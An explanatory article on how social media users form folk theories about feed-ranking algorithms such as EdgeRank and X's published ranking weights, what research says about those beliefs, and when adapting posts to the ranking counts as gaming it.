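# How social media users' beliefs about feed ranking lead them to game it, and what this does to the variety of content people see

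## How a feed decides which posts to show

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees when they open Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X or a similar service. On most of these services, software called a feed-ranking algorithm chooses and orders the posts separately for each person. It uses signals, which are recorded actions such as a like, a reply, a share or a pause over a photograph. The algorithm largely determines a post's reach, the number of people the service shows it to.

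Users cannot see how the software ranks posts, so they form informal beliefs about it, which researchers call folk theories. Many people act on these beliefs to change what the feed shows, which is called gaming. Some tag friends in a post, naming them so that it also appears on their profiles. Others trade likes in organised groups, or avoid clicking on something interesting because they don't want to see many similar posts afterwards. In 2015, researchers who had studied tagging on Facebook suggested that gaming exposes audiences to more unwanted posts, but may also bring them more varied and surprising ones. Whether the researchers were right depends partly on how tags, likes and skipped posts affect the ranking.

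### EdgeRank

The earliest feeds put the newest post first. Facebook moved away from that order after it introduced its News Feed in 2006, and at a developer conference in 2010 its engineers described the formula they were using, called EdgeRank. It treated every action on a post, such as publishing it, liking it, commenting on it or tagging someone in it, as an "edge." For each edge, the software multiplied three numbers together, and then it added up the products.

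score = sum over edges of (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity was an estimate of how close the viewer was to the person behind the edge, based on signals such as profile visits and messages. Weight depended on the type of edge, with a comment worth more than a like. Time decay shrank as the edge aged. In an invented example, a comment by the viewer's sister might have an affinity of 0.9, a weight of 4 and a decay of 0.5, which multiply to 1.8. A fresh like from a distant acquaintance might have values of 0.1, 1 and 1, which multiply to 0.1. The sister's comment counts eighteen times as much, although it is older.

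Facebook's EdgeRank formula is simple enough to remember, and it suggests an obvious strategy of quickly collecting edges (interactions such as likes and comments) from people close to the audience. By 2013 Facebook had replaced it with a machine-learned model, which Lars Backstrom, one of the company's engineering managers, said had as many as 100,000 weights. But the folk theories of the 2010s developed around systems like EdgeRank, and the idea that a post earns points with each like has outlasted the formula.

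### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

Outsiders can study the feed system of X, formerly Twitter, in more detail than any other modern system because the company has put much of its code online. X (2026) documents the steps behind "For You", the default feed, in the xai-org/x-algorithm repository on GitHub. Other large platforms work in broadly the same way, but they differ in the details and disclose less about them.

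When someone opens the app, the software first fetches their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, mainly from a store of recent posts by those accounts and a search of the whole network for posts by people they don't follow. Facebook similarly shows users "connected content" alongside posts from people they may not yet know, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*.

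Finding posts from strangers that a user will like is the harder job. The classic approach is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar records. Suppose Ana and Ben have both liked the same forty posts about baking bread, and Ben then likes a video about repairing old clocks. The software offers the video to Ana, and it can do this without any information about the video's subject. Researchers were using this method in the early 1990s to sort e-mail and online news discussions.

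X gets a similar result without comparing people pair by pair. One neural network turns the viewer's features and history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. For example, with made-up lists of two numbers, a post at (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.75 for a viewer at (0.9, 0.1) but 0.35 for a viewer at (0.1, 0.9). Recent behaviour feeds into the viewer's list, so a change in what someone clicks should change which posts are considered for their feed. The models also learn from everybody's behaviour at once, so one person's likes on clock posts affect what other people see, more than most users would guess.

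Before scoring posts, the software removes duplicates, old posts, the viewer's own posts, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted keywords. It scores the rest and keeps the 50 with the highest scores. A second filter then removes spam, violence and the like. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code as it stood in August 2026, the viewer sees 35 posts, and the other 15 are spares to replace any that the second filter removes. Finally, a separate program inserts ads and may reorder ordinary posts so that the ads appear next to suitable ones.

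### The score

Most of the folk theories are about the scoring step. For each candidate post, a model adapted from Grok, the chatbot model built by X's sister company xAI, estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of many actions. X named fifteen in its May 2026 documentation, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the August total at about sixty predictions, some of them for quantities such as seconds of viewing. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds the results.

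score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

X gives positive weights to actions it wants more of and negative weights to blocking, muting, reporting and tapping "not interested". It scores each post separately for each potential viewer, so a post's reach is the number of feeds in which it scores high enough to be shown.

The May version of the code showed this formula without the weights. X added them on 13 August 2026 and presented the release as a way for people to work out for themselves "whether the system is fair" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) reproduces the full list, and its main figures match those that *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) took from Business Insider. The weights have changed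 since. The right-hand column below gives the values reported in early December in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code with the help of an AI model. A dash marks a weight that his list leaves out.

| Predicted action | 13 August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply, to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
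| Reply, otherwise | 5 | – |
| Quote | 5 | – |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | – |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | – |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

For example, suppose two posts are competing for a place in one person's feed under the August weights, with invented probabilities. The model predicts that post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, so A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. Post B has a 0.04 chance of each, so it scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.22 and ranks above A, even though the person is less likely to like it.

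If the model also predicts a 0.003 chance that the viewer will tap "not interested" on B, B's score drops by 43.2 × 0.003, or 0.13, to 0.09, and A ranks first. A predicted 0.0005 chance of a report would have lowered B's score by nearly as much, 0.12.

The relationship between viewer and author can reverse the order again. If B is an original post and the viewer and author follow each other, the reply weight for B is 20 and B's score rises to 0.69. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that this bonus applies only to the predicted reply, so a friend's post gains very little if the viewer is unlikely to reply.

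X weights a copied link forty times as heavily as a like, partly because it values copied links more. The other reason, according to a comment in the code, is that people like posts all the time but rarely copy links, so the predicted probability of a copied link is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the total. The same applies to reports. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of past actions. Many people missed this when they read the August list as a table of points per like received. Past likes affect the total only indirectly, because the model learns from them to make its predictions, whereas edges entered the sum directly in EdgeRank.

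The software then adjusts the sum. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, it compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, which ranks the post below any with a positive total. It reduces the score to 75 per cent for posts by accounts the viewer does not follow, and for replies and reposts by accounts the viewer does follow. In the invented example, if A comes from an account the viewer does not follow and B is an original post from a followed account that does not follow the viewer back, A drops to 0.075 and B ranks higher with 0.09. Further adjustments limit repetition and give little-seen posts by small accounts some trial exposure.

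### Weights that move

The August table was out of date within weeks. By Mick's count, the weight on "not interested" went to −47.52 in late September, −52.27 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, since doubling every weight would leave every post where it was. The weight on a like has also risen, so one predicted "not interested" offset about 86 predicted likes in August and offsets about 79 now. The penalty has grown relative to a reply, provided the ordinary reply weight is still 5. On that assumption, the December figures put post A at 0.12 and post B at 0.06, a wider gap than before.

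Older published weights are more out of date. NYU's CSMaP reported in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that, under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 75 if the post's author answered it. In August 2026 an ordinary reply was worth five retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that platforms often adjust such weights, and that Twitter had already edited the file once since releasing it.

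X also changes which predictions it relies on. Elon Musk, its owner, said in October that the company was developing models that better predict how long users view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X has begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says such a post gets no credit for its predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final setting needed for this is turned on.

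### What users can observe

Ordinary users see their own feed in its final order, the public counts of likes and replies, and on many services the number of views their own posts receive. On X, they can now also use a tool that the company announced alongside the August release to look up labels that might limit the visibility of their account or posts. Facebook users have less information. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes several models working together, with input signals that "change frequently".

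A post's rank depends mostly on the model's predictions, which users can't see. X's published weights are of limited use to someone who can't tell whether the model gives their post a 0.04 or a 0.004 chance of a reply from a given reader. X has released a small trained version of the model that anyone can run, but not the full model or the data behind it. Leibniz-HBI makes a related complaint in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Earlier code openly showed that Twitter was measuring how posts by Musk, Republicans and Democrats performed, but any preference in the current system lies in the trained model, where people reading the code can't see it.

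Users can draw the wrong conclusions about ranking even when they observe their feeds carefully. If a user refreshes X within three minutes, the software may reuse the posts it has already scored, so someone who likes a post and refreshes to see the effect may see none. Following an author switches off 26 of the visibility checks that X applies to strangers' posts, so an author's followers can all see a post that the software has dropped from everybody else's feed. Authors therefore learn little about a post's wider visibility by asking friends who follow them whether they can see it.

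Users also have trouble isolating what affects a post's reach. Someone who tags five friends in a photograph and gets 200 views does not know how many views it would have had without the tags. They can post another photograph untagged, but it will appear on a different day and compete with different posts, and the ranking weights may have changed. The platform can test the effect of tags by splitting viewers at random, while users have only a handful of their own posts and whatever other users tell them.

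## What users believe about the ranking and how often they are right

When a post does badly, the person who posted it usually has an explanation, such as that it went up at the wrong hour, it contained a link, or the platform is hiding it. The explanation is a folk theory if the person would also use it to plan their next post. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz et al., 2018) describes folk theories as "intuitive, informal theories" that people use to explain what a technological system does. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) adds that people also use them to decide how to behave towards the system.

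Someone who expects a particular photo to do well is making a guess about one case. A person who thinks photos do well because the software favours them has a folk theory, which includes a cause and applies to every future photo. A researcher could test this theory by showing comparable photos and texts to randomly chosen viewers and counting the results. Users can rarely do that, so they judge a theory by its usefulness. DeVito and colleagues consider a theory "good enough" if it helps a person reach their goals, whether or not it is correct.

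People can do quite well with a wrong theory. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* describes a 1986 study of home thermostats by Willett Kempton. Some householders thought the thermostat switched the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is close to the truth. Others thought it worked like a tap, with more heat flowing the further they turned it. The tap theory is wrong, but in some cases the people who held it used less energy.

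Media scholars often use a wider term, the "algorithmic imaginary", which Taina Bucher introduced for the ways people imagine and experience algorithms and what those imaginings lead them to do. The term covers feelings as well as beliefs, so a person who feels uneasily watched by their feed has an algorithmic imaginary even if they have no idea how the feed works. *Theorizing stories about algorithms as a mechanism* (Schellewald, 2022) examines how the stories people tell each other form and maintain such imaginaries. Gaming the ranking depends more narrowly on beliefs about what causes a post to appear.

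### Ten theories about one feed

In the mid-2010s many people had no beliefs about how feeds were ranked because they did not know that ranking existed. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, a 2015 study of 40 Facebook users, 62.5 per cent were unaware of the News Feed algorithm, and their first reactions on learning of it were surprise and anger. The title quotes one wrong explanation a person might give for not seeing a friend's posts if they didn't know that software was choosing what they saw.

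In a 2016 follow-up, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after they used a tool called FeedVis. The tool showed each person's News Feed beside all their friends' posts, so they could see what Facebook had left out. It also sorted friends by how often their posts appeared in the feed. The researchers collected ten theories about the ranking, which Quartz lists with quotations from the participants.

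| Theory | What the person believes |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see |
| Global popularity | The more likes and comments a post gets, the more people see it |
| Control panel | Hiding posts and changing settings changes the feed |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a post with a photo or video |
| Original content | A photo you upload travels further than one you reshare |
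| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly can fill up other people's feeds |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra prominence |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook perceives everything about you in ways nobody can know |
| Randomness | Facebook shows an arbitrary share of each friend's posts |

Nobody outside Facebook could check these theories at the time, because a machine-learned model had by then replaced EdgeRank. X's published code allows a rough comparison, though it comes from a different platform a decade later. The personal engagement theory fits X well, since X ranks posts partly on the viewer's past behaviour, as EdgeRank did with its affinity term. The original-content theory is partly right for X, which lowers the scores of reposts by accounts the viewer follows. The global popularity theory is only indirectly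 right, since X does not include past likes in the sum it uses to score a post.

The theory of loud friends is the least accurate in this comparison. One participant imagined somebody pasting "free the penguins" repeatedly until it buried everyone else's messages. X removes duplicates before scoring. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article about X's August code on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that X also multiplies an author's later posts in the same feed by a shrinking factor, which can fall to 0.25. A post that would have scored 0.20 on its own could therefore score as little as 0.05 at the end of a run of posts by the same author.

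Forty interviews can show which theories exist, but not how common each one is. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter from 3,375 people. In a second study, of 1,547 people, they used factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping answers that tend to go together, to identify the underlying theories. They then repeated the analysis with 1,597 more people. However, a metaphor conveys an attitude better than a cause, so the method is less informative about what anyone would do to get a post seen.

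### Where the theories come from

DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly students at or near a Midwestern university, about how they had arrived at their beliefs about the ranking. Each participant discussed the platform they posted on most, which was Facebook for twelve of them, Instagram for ten and Twitter for six. The interviewer noted every factor the participant thought affected who saw their posts, and the participant then arranged index cards showing these factors to explain how the ranking worked. The interviewer then added cards for factors the participant had not mentioned, such as location or time of posting, and asked them to adjust the arrangement.

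Nearly all the participants (89 per cent) based beliefs about the ranking on the platform itself. One, whose brother's Instagram recommendations were mostly cats with occasional wrestling videos, attributed the wrestling to a single old like on a post featuring the wrestler John Cena. An exchange student saw that friends in the United States did not appear above friends in Singapore and concluded that location didn't matter. Another participant noticed a button for seeing less of a certain kind of content and reasoned that content must be an important factor. This inference is clever, but it assumes that a platform only builds buttons that affect the ranking.

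Half the participants also used outside information, mainly from friends, partners and news articles. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments drove the Facebook feed, and took the theory as confirmed when a partner, who had read it in a Reddit post, said the same thing. The theory was broadly right, but the partner's agreement was weak evidence because the partner was repeating something read online. A false theory could gain support the same way.

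The participants who relied only on the platform all had above-average scores on a test of internet skills, and those who relied only on other people all had below-average scores. But even skilled participants did not always run controlled tests. One of them, a student from India, was getting little response to photos meant for friends back home. While searching Instagram for a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, started adding them and got more attention, some of it from the intended audience. The student now believes hashtags are the main factor in distribution on Instagram. They may have helped, but the student had no untagged posts from the same period for comparison.

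DeVito and colleagues classed 60.7 per cent of their participants' theories as malleable. One participant claimed to understand 10 to 20 per cent of how the Facebook feed worked, and tripled the number of factors in their model after seeing the extra cards. Another 28.6 per cent held rigid theories, and one of them rejected every new card because they trusted their own observations. The remaining three people could not be classified from their interviews. Those with rigid theories had mostly worked alone, extrapolating from what they saw on the platform without much correction from others. The sample was 28 young people from one university area, so these percentages can't stand for users in general, but it is plausible that people who develop their theories alone are more certain of them.

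### Beliefs that suggest something to do

Some theories help people decide what to do next, while others mainly discourage them from trying. In a 2021 study, DeVito attributes part of this difference to how detailed a theory is. For seven weeks, 25 LGBTQ+ users of social platforms answered prompts, drew maps of how their feeds worked and kept diaries, and DeVito then interviewed them. DeVito chose this group because misjudging an audience can have worse consequences for them than embarrassment. All 25 knew that some automatic process was at work, unlike the majority who did not know in 2015, but they were more alert than most users and the public had had several more years to notice.

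DeVito sorted users' thinking into four levels. At the simplest, people know only that something is happening; one participant called it "internet magic". At the second, they know the effect, such as that software picks which posts their friends see, but not how it works. At the third, they have a list of factors, which they reorder as they go along. At the most detailed level, they also have a procedure in mind. In one participant's map, a post that collected likes quickly went to the top of the feed, and any other post went to a niche audience chosen on other criteria.

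These levels affected how people responded when a platform changed. People at the two simpler levels, whom DeVito calls functional theorists, tended to wait and watch, try things out for an hour or so, and make small changes to habits such as privacy settings. Some failed to adapt and ended up posting much less. Those at the two more detailed levels, the structural theorists, changed their tactics to suit the ranking and largely succeeded. One recruited nine friends to test whether Facebook reactions such as love and anger affected distribution differently. A more detailed theory isn't necessarily true, but it gives people more things to try, and trying things can expose an error.

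Eslami and colleagues found a similar shortage of usable theories. At the end of their sessions, they gave participants tasks that required controlling the feed. Participants used only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and the control panel, both of which lead directly to an action, such as liking someone's posts more or hiding unwanted ones. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of anything to do. A participant who had to get a cousin's story into her feed said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

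Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, interviewed 20 Instagram users and found versions of five theories from earlier research, which see algorithms as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. They also found three new theories. Users with a "controllable" theory believe they can manage what Instagram shows them. Those with a "representative" theory believe a feed reflects a person's interests and identity, so they treat someone else's feed as a clue to who that person is. Those with an "influential" theory believe algorithms shape what people think and do. Only the controllable theory is mainly about what the user can change, and a person who thinks of the algorithm as intangible has little reason to experiment with it.

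*Whoever needs to see it, will see it* (2025) studies TikTok creators who believe the algorithm will carry their videos to the right viewers, a partly spiritual belief that researchers call algorithmic conspirituality. The belief is very hard to refute and gives creators no need to experiment, because if a video reaches 50 people, they can conclude that those were the 50 who needed it.

### Can people learn a ranking by watching it?

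Interview studies record what people believe about feed ranking but seldom test those beliefs against a ranking whose rules the researchers know. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) built 25 rankings for such a test in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States through two online survey platforms and assigned each person to one ranking, about 50 people per ranking.

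Participants first studied a feed of political posts from X, with posts the ranking scored highly at the top and posts it scored very low at the bottom. The posts had their text, date and counts of likes, replies, reposts and views, but participants got no explanation of the order. In a practice round, they saw two new posts, chose the one the ranking would put higher, and learned whether they were right. The final round was the same but without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

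Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if a ranking was available, meaning the idea behind it comes easily to mind; compact, meaning a person can hold it as one idea; and aligned, meaning the person and the software would apply the idea in the same way. A ranking by number of likes meets all three conditions. So does a ranking by severe toxicity, although a complex language model does the scoring, because people notice abuse and largely agree with the model about it. Ranking by the number of first-person pronouns is simple arithmetic, but it is not available because hardly anyone thinks of it. A ranking that favours well-written posts if they have more than the median number of likes, and badly written posts if they have fewer, is not compact. A ranking by likes after random noise has been added to the counts is not aligned.

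People predicted the rankings that met all three conditions with 85 per cent accuracy, and the others with 54 per cent. Accuracy was 79.6 per cent for the hardest to predict of the rankings that met all three, and 61.6 per cent for the easiest of the others. Complexity alone made little difference, which is the more surprising result because people often call for simple chronological feeds on the grounds that nobody can understand anything else.

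Participants also described how they thought their ranking worked. Those who described it completely correctly got 97.5 per cent of the predictions right, and those who had it completely wrong got 55 per cent. So participants had trouble working out the ranking, but could easily apply it once they had. In the conditions where engagement played no part, 44 per cent of participants believed that it did, and 19 per cent wrongly believed that posting time did. Every post shows its like count, and people arrived expecting likes to matter.

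There is less evidence that all three conditions are necessary than that they are sufficient together. In the statistical model, no single condition or pair of conditions had a significant effect, but the estimates are imprecise. For example, the estimate for alignment alone implies a rise in accuracy from about 48 to 58 per cent, but the true effect could plausibly be zero or larger than this. Participants also compared posts from opposite ends of the ranking, which are easier to tell apart than adjacent posts in a feed.

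Popowski and colleagues did not test a working platform's ranking or one that differed from person to person, and their participants had minutes to learn a ranking, while ordinary users have years. They expect most platforms' rankings to be hard to predict because they combine too many unrelated considerations. X's ranking seems to fit that description, since its software combines many model predictions that users can't see, and the weights change. But the researchers allow that "it picks what I like" may be both available and aligned for a personal feed. A viewer with that theory could predict quite well which of two videos they will see, but it would be much less useful to an author trying to predict which of two captions will reach strangers.

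A theory of how a feed ranks posts can predict their order well and still not help people move their own posts up. In the experiment, ranking posts by likes gave the same order as ranking them by replies, reposts or views, since popular posts had more of everything. One participant always put the post with fewer words on top and scored 87 per cent, although her ranking ignored word count. It took likes, subtracted twenty times the reposts and divided by views. Shortening her own posts would not have moved them up that ranking unless shorter posts also happened to attract more likes or fewer reposts. People who game a feed rely on knowing which changes to a post will raise its rank, and the 85 per cent figure does not measure that knowledge.

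### The case of #fyp

Many TikTok users add the hashtag #fyp, short for "For You page", because they believe it helps their videos reach that page, the app's main feed. In Vice's *TikTok Users Are Inventing Wild Theories to Explain Its Mysterious Algorithm*, the reporter estimated that probably half the videos she saw carried #fyp or one of its variants. She found no proof that the tags worked. They looked as if they worked because so many people used them, but their popularity is not evidence that they do.

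Suppose that 80,000 of 100,000 new videos carry the tag #fyp and that one video in a hundred becomes a hit, with or without the tag. There will be 800 hits with the tag and 200 without, so users will see it on four out of five hits. Now suppose that the tag does harm, lowering a video's chance of becoming a hit from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. There will be 640 hits with the tag, and it will still appear on about 76 per cent of all hits. To tell whether the tag helps, a user would also need to know how often it appears on videos that failed, which the For You page rarely shows.

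WeRSM, a site about social media marketing, describes a test of For You hashtags by Hootsuite, which sells tools for managing social media accounts. According to WeRSM, the testers posted a few videos without hashtags from one test account, left them up for a week, then deleted them, reposted them with every For You tag they could find, and waited again. Reach did not increase. One tagged video got a few more likes, some untagged ones got more views, and the tester called the difference negligible.

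This test is better than looking at hits, because the same videos ran both with the tag and without it. But "a few" videos on one account can't reveal a modest effect when view counts vary as much as they do on social media. If a third of otherwise similar videos get less than 0.37 times or more than 2.7 times the typical number of views, it would take about 470 videos in each group to detect a 20 per cent gain reliably. Posting the same videos twice would reduce that number, but not to a handful. The tagged versions also all ran in the later week, to people who might have seen the originals. The test makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small benefit or a small penalty remains possible.

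A better argument against #fyp is that it doesn't indicate a video's topic. TikTok uses hashtags to match videos with the subjects a viewer seeks out, and a tag on half of all videos, whatever their subject, gives the software almost nothing to match. The Hootsuite tester concluded that she would think twice about giving it caption space when she could use a specific tag such as #cutedogs.

Vice describes another popular belief, the "batch" theory, which is harder to dismiss. It holds that TikTok shows each video to a small group, then to a larger one if enough of the first group respond. Some users tried to test this by asking viewers to comment with the number of likes the video had when they saw it, expecting the likes to rise in jumps. The results were inconclusive, and would have been even if the theory were right, because likes can come in bursts for many reasons. X does have something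 like a first batch. Antipov found settings in the August code that lift new posts by small accounts towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in some strangers' feeds. By December, Mick reports, X was giving posts this trial only among people who read the post's language. TikTok may do something similar, but its users' like counts are not evidence that it does.

### One report against 468 likes

X published its weights on 13 August 2026, and a false reading of them spread immediately. A report had a weight of −234 and a like had a weight of 0.5, so people divided one by the other and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The same day, Malk's thread *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, which offered to explain the code so that anyone could understand it, warned that "One report can destroy your entire post."

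The conclusion is wrong, although the division is correct. In the scoring formula, each weight multiplies the model's estimate of how likely a particular viewer is to take an action. The report term therefore counts even if nobody has reported the post, and an actual report does not subtract 234 from any score.

If the software multiplied counts, a post with 10,000 likes and 22 reports would score 5,000 minus 5,148, and a couple of dozen hostile people could push down a popular post. The real formula uses predicted probabilities. According to Antipov, X says that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, a post with a 0.05 predicted probability of a like would have a 0.00005 predicted probability of a report. The like would add 0.025 to the score and the report would subtract 0.0117, less than half as much.

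On 14 August, a day after the release, X's developers added an explanation to the code that also covers what real reports do. The model learns from reports, which mainly affect what X recommends to people who behave like the person who reported the post. Reports count for the ranking only if the person came across the post in the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat, opens the post directly and reports it together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. People who post and believe the 468 figure might fear such groups more than they need to, and groups that believe it might overestimate their own power.

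The conditions that Popowski and colleagues tested offer a good explanation for why so many people misread the list. Everyone can see how many likes a post has, but nobody browsing X can see a predicted probability, so readers substituted the visible count for the hidden probability. The wrong reading is also shorter to state than the correct one. Something similar happened with Twitter's earlier release in 2023. The former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen, in a post that NYU's CSMaP reproduced, pointed out that each term in the formula was a predicted probability, but the claim that a reply is worth 27 retweets was easier to repeat.

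Ratios between weights are informative if people also consider the probabilities. Mick still converts X's penalties into likes in his updates, but he writes that the "not interested" penalty is X's guess about a viewer multiplied by 55.72 and "not a fine per tap." Converting a penalty into likes is accurate only when the penalized action and a like are equally likely, which they almost never are.

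### What the platforms' own explanations settle

X's note establishes what the weights multiply, which users could not have learned by watching the feed. Reports affect ranking indirectly because the model learns from them, but the note does not let an author work out how much twenty genuine reports from home-feed readers would reduce a post's reach tomorrow. The note also covers only ranking. X separately labels some posts as spam or abuse, and a post with certain labels stops appearing to strangers whatever its score.

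Many users who lose views suspect a shadowban, a limit on visibility that the platform applies without telling them. In August, X launched a tool that lets an account's owner download a summary of the labels that may have restricted the account or its posts over the past month. It began as a trial with a random group of eligible accounts at least a year old. The summary can confirm that X applied a label, but an owner who finds none still doesn't know why a post got few views, and may go back to their original theory.

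TikTok's explanations rule out much less. In its Apple app store listing, TikTok said that the For You page depends on "what you watch, like, and share", which fits nearly every theory users have. The company repeatedly declined to answer Vice's specific questions about the ranking. Meta names many of Facebook's signals, but also warns that they change frequently. Users can learn from general statements like these that their behaviour matters, but not how much any action matters, which they would want to know when choosing between two tactics.

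Becca Lewis, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Vice that secrecy about ranking breeds urban legends and distrust. Vice also noted the argument for secrecy, that if everyone had a list of the attributes that lift a post, everyone would use them. Knight First Amendment Institute researchers raised the same risk when Twitter released its code in 2023. X's release in August 2026 illustrates both arguments, since it corrected some old beliefs but within a day had also led to a new false one and to advice on how to post.

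No study here measured whether people give up a folk theory after a platform contradicts it, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. In the 2018 interviews, participants with rigid theories trusted their own observations over anything an interviewer gave them. Popowski and colleagues cite a common theory that the platform shows whatever suits the company, and a person who believes this can take an official denial as further support. People with malleable theories are more likely to change their minds if the correction reaches them, but they may hear it from a friend who read a thread like Malk's.

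## When adapting to the ranking counts as gaming it

A baker who believes that comments make a post rank higher can write something people want to discuss, ask friends to comment, or pay a stranger for fifty comments. Most people would call paying for comments cheating and see nothing wrong with writing a better post. People would disagree about asking friends, partly because they mean different things by "gaming".

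Some people use "gaming" to mean breaking the platform's rules. Others use it to mean sending a false signal, such as a like from someone who doesn't care for the post. The widest sense covers anything a person does to change the ranking, whether or not it is honest or allowed.

### Seven test cases

All seven actions in this table are gaming in the widest sense if a person does them to change what a feed shows, but the two narrower meanings classify them differently.

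| Act | Does it break a rule? | Does it send a false signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging a friend who is in the photo | No | No |
| Tagging a friend who is not in the photo | Yes in an Instagram contest, otherwise not usually | Yes |
| Adding an unrelated brand name to a status | Depends on the platform and the quantity | Yes |
| Writing a stronger opening line | No | No, if the post delivers what the line promises |
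| Asking for comments | Facebook lowers the post's reach | Not in itself |
| Liking a post only to help its author | No, unless the author likes something in return | Yes, if a like means enjoyment |
| Not liking a post one enjoyed | No | Only if silence is a signal |

Tagging a friend who is in the photo is the ordinary use of the feature, and the signal is accurate even if the person mainly hopes to reach the friend's friends. Tagging someone who wasn't there is a false signal, but few rules deal with it. Instagram's *Promotions* forbids contest organizers from tagging content inaccurately or encouraging entrants to tag themselves in photos they aren't in. These rules don't cover an ordinary holiday photo that tags five absent friends.

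The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie describes Facebook users who add the name of an unrelated brand to a status update, hoping that the software will show it to more of their friends. The name is a false signal about the post's subject. X's manipulation policy, *Authenticity* (2025), bans excessive unrelated hashtags and the use of popular hashtags to draw attention to an account. X's *About rules and best practices with account behaviors* warns that people who post unrelated material to a trending topic to get attention could lose their accounts. Facebook has a similar rule about captions, which Meta's *Cracking down on spammy content to make it easier to break through* (2025) illustrates with a picture of a cute dog captioned with airplane facts. Accounts that do this reach only their followers and can't earn money from their posts. Adding one unrelated brand name to a status update probably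 doesn't break any of these rules.

Few people would say that writing a stronger opening line is gaming the ranking. Suppose the baker starts with "Our oven caught fire at six this morning" instead of "Some news from the bakery" because she thinks the software counts the seconds people spend on a post. Her readers are better off, and the software gets no false signal. But if she writes "You won't believe what happened today" above a routine price list, people will click on something they don't want, and the software will record their clicks as interest.

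Facebook penalises some requests for comments without forbidding them, so it is unclear whether making one breaks a rule. Under Meta's *Engagement Bait*, Facebook leaves up posts that explicitly ask for votes, shares, comments, tags or likes, but lowers their reach. It exempts specific calls to action, such as help in finding a missing person, and posts that ask people to show whether they support an issue. Meta also advises creators to post things that lead to meaningful interactions, such as answering questions. A baker who asks "Which loaf should we bake on Friday?" may be following this advice or posting engagement bait.

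A like given only to help the author is misleading if a like means "I enjoyed this", but not if it means "I support this person". Suppose Ana likes her cousin's clock video out of loyalty. Collaborative filtering may then recommend clock videos to Ben because he likes the same bread videos as Ana. Nobody forbids a single like of this kind, but X bans "coordinating to exchange engagement", so Ana's like would break X's rules if her cousin had agreed to like one of her posts in return.

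Someone who enjoys a post but withholds a like to keep similar posts out of their feed differs only in purpose from someone who enjoys it and doesn't bother to tap. No platform forbids withholding a like, and doing so isn't a false signal, because then the person who didn't bother to tap would be sending one too.

### Judging an act by its purpose

From here on, gaming means acting on a belief about the ranking in order to change what it shows to oneself or others. The term does not imply wrongdoing and covers the baker's opening line as well as fifty bought comments.

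If gaming were defined by a platform's rules, the definition would change whenever the platform edited them. According to the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, Facebook announced in December 2021 that it was lowering the reach of Pages that posted videos mostly made by others. By October 2023 it had stopped doing so. In March 2026 ProPakistani (2026) reported rules under which Facebook lowers the reach of re-uploaded videos, and of other people's videos with a new border, caption or speed. Under that definition, a Page that reposted videos throughout these years would have gone from gaming Facebook to not gaming it and back again, without changing what it did.

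The false-signal definition is more stable and picks out the acts most likely to mislead a model that learns from behaviour. But it leaves out honest acts that still change who sees what, such as tagging friends who really are in the photo in order to reach their friends. If thousands of people do this, it can alter the variety of content in other people's feeds as much as false tags can.

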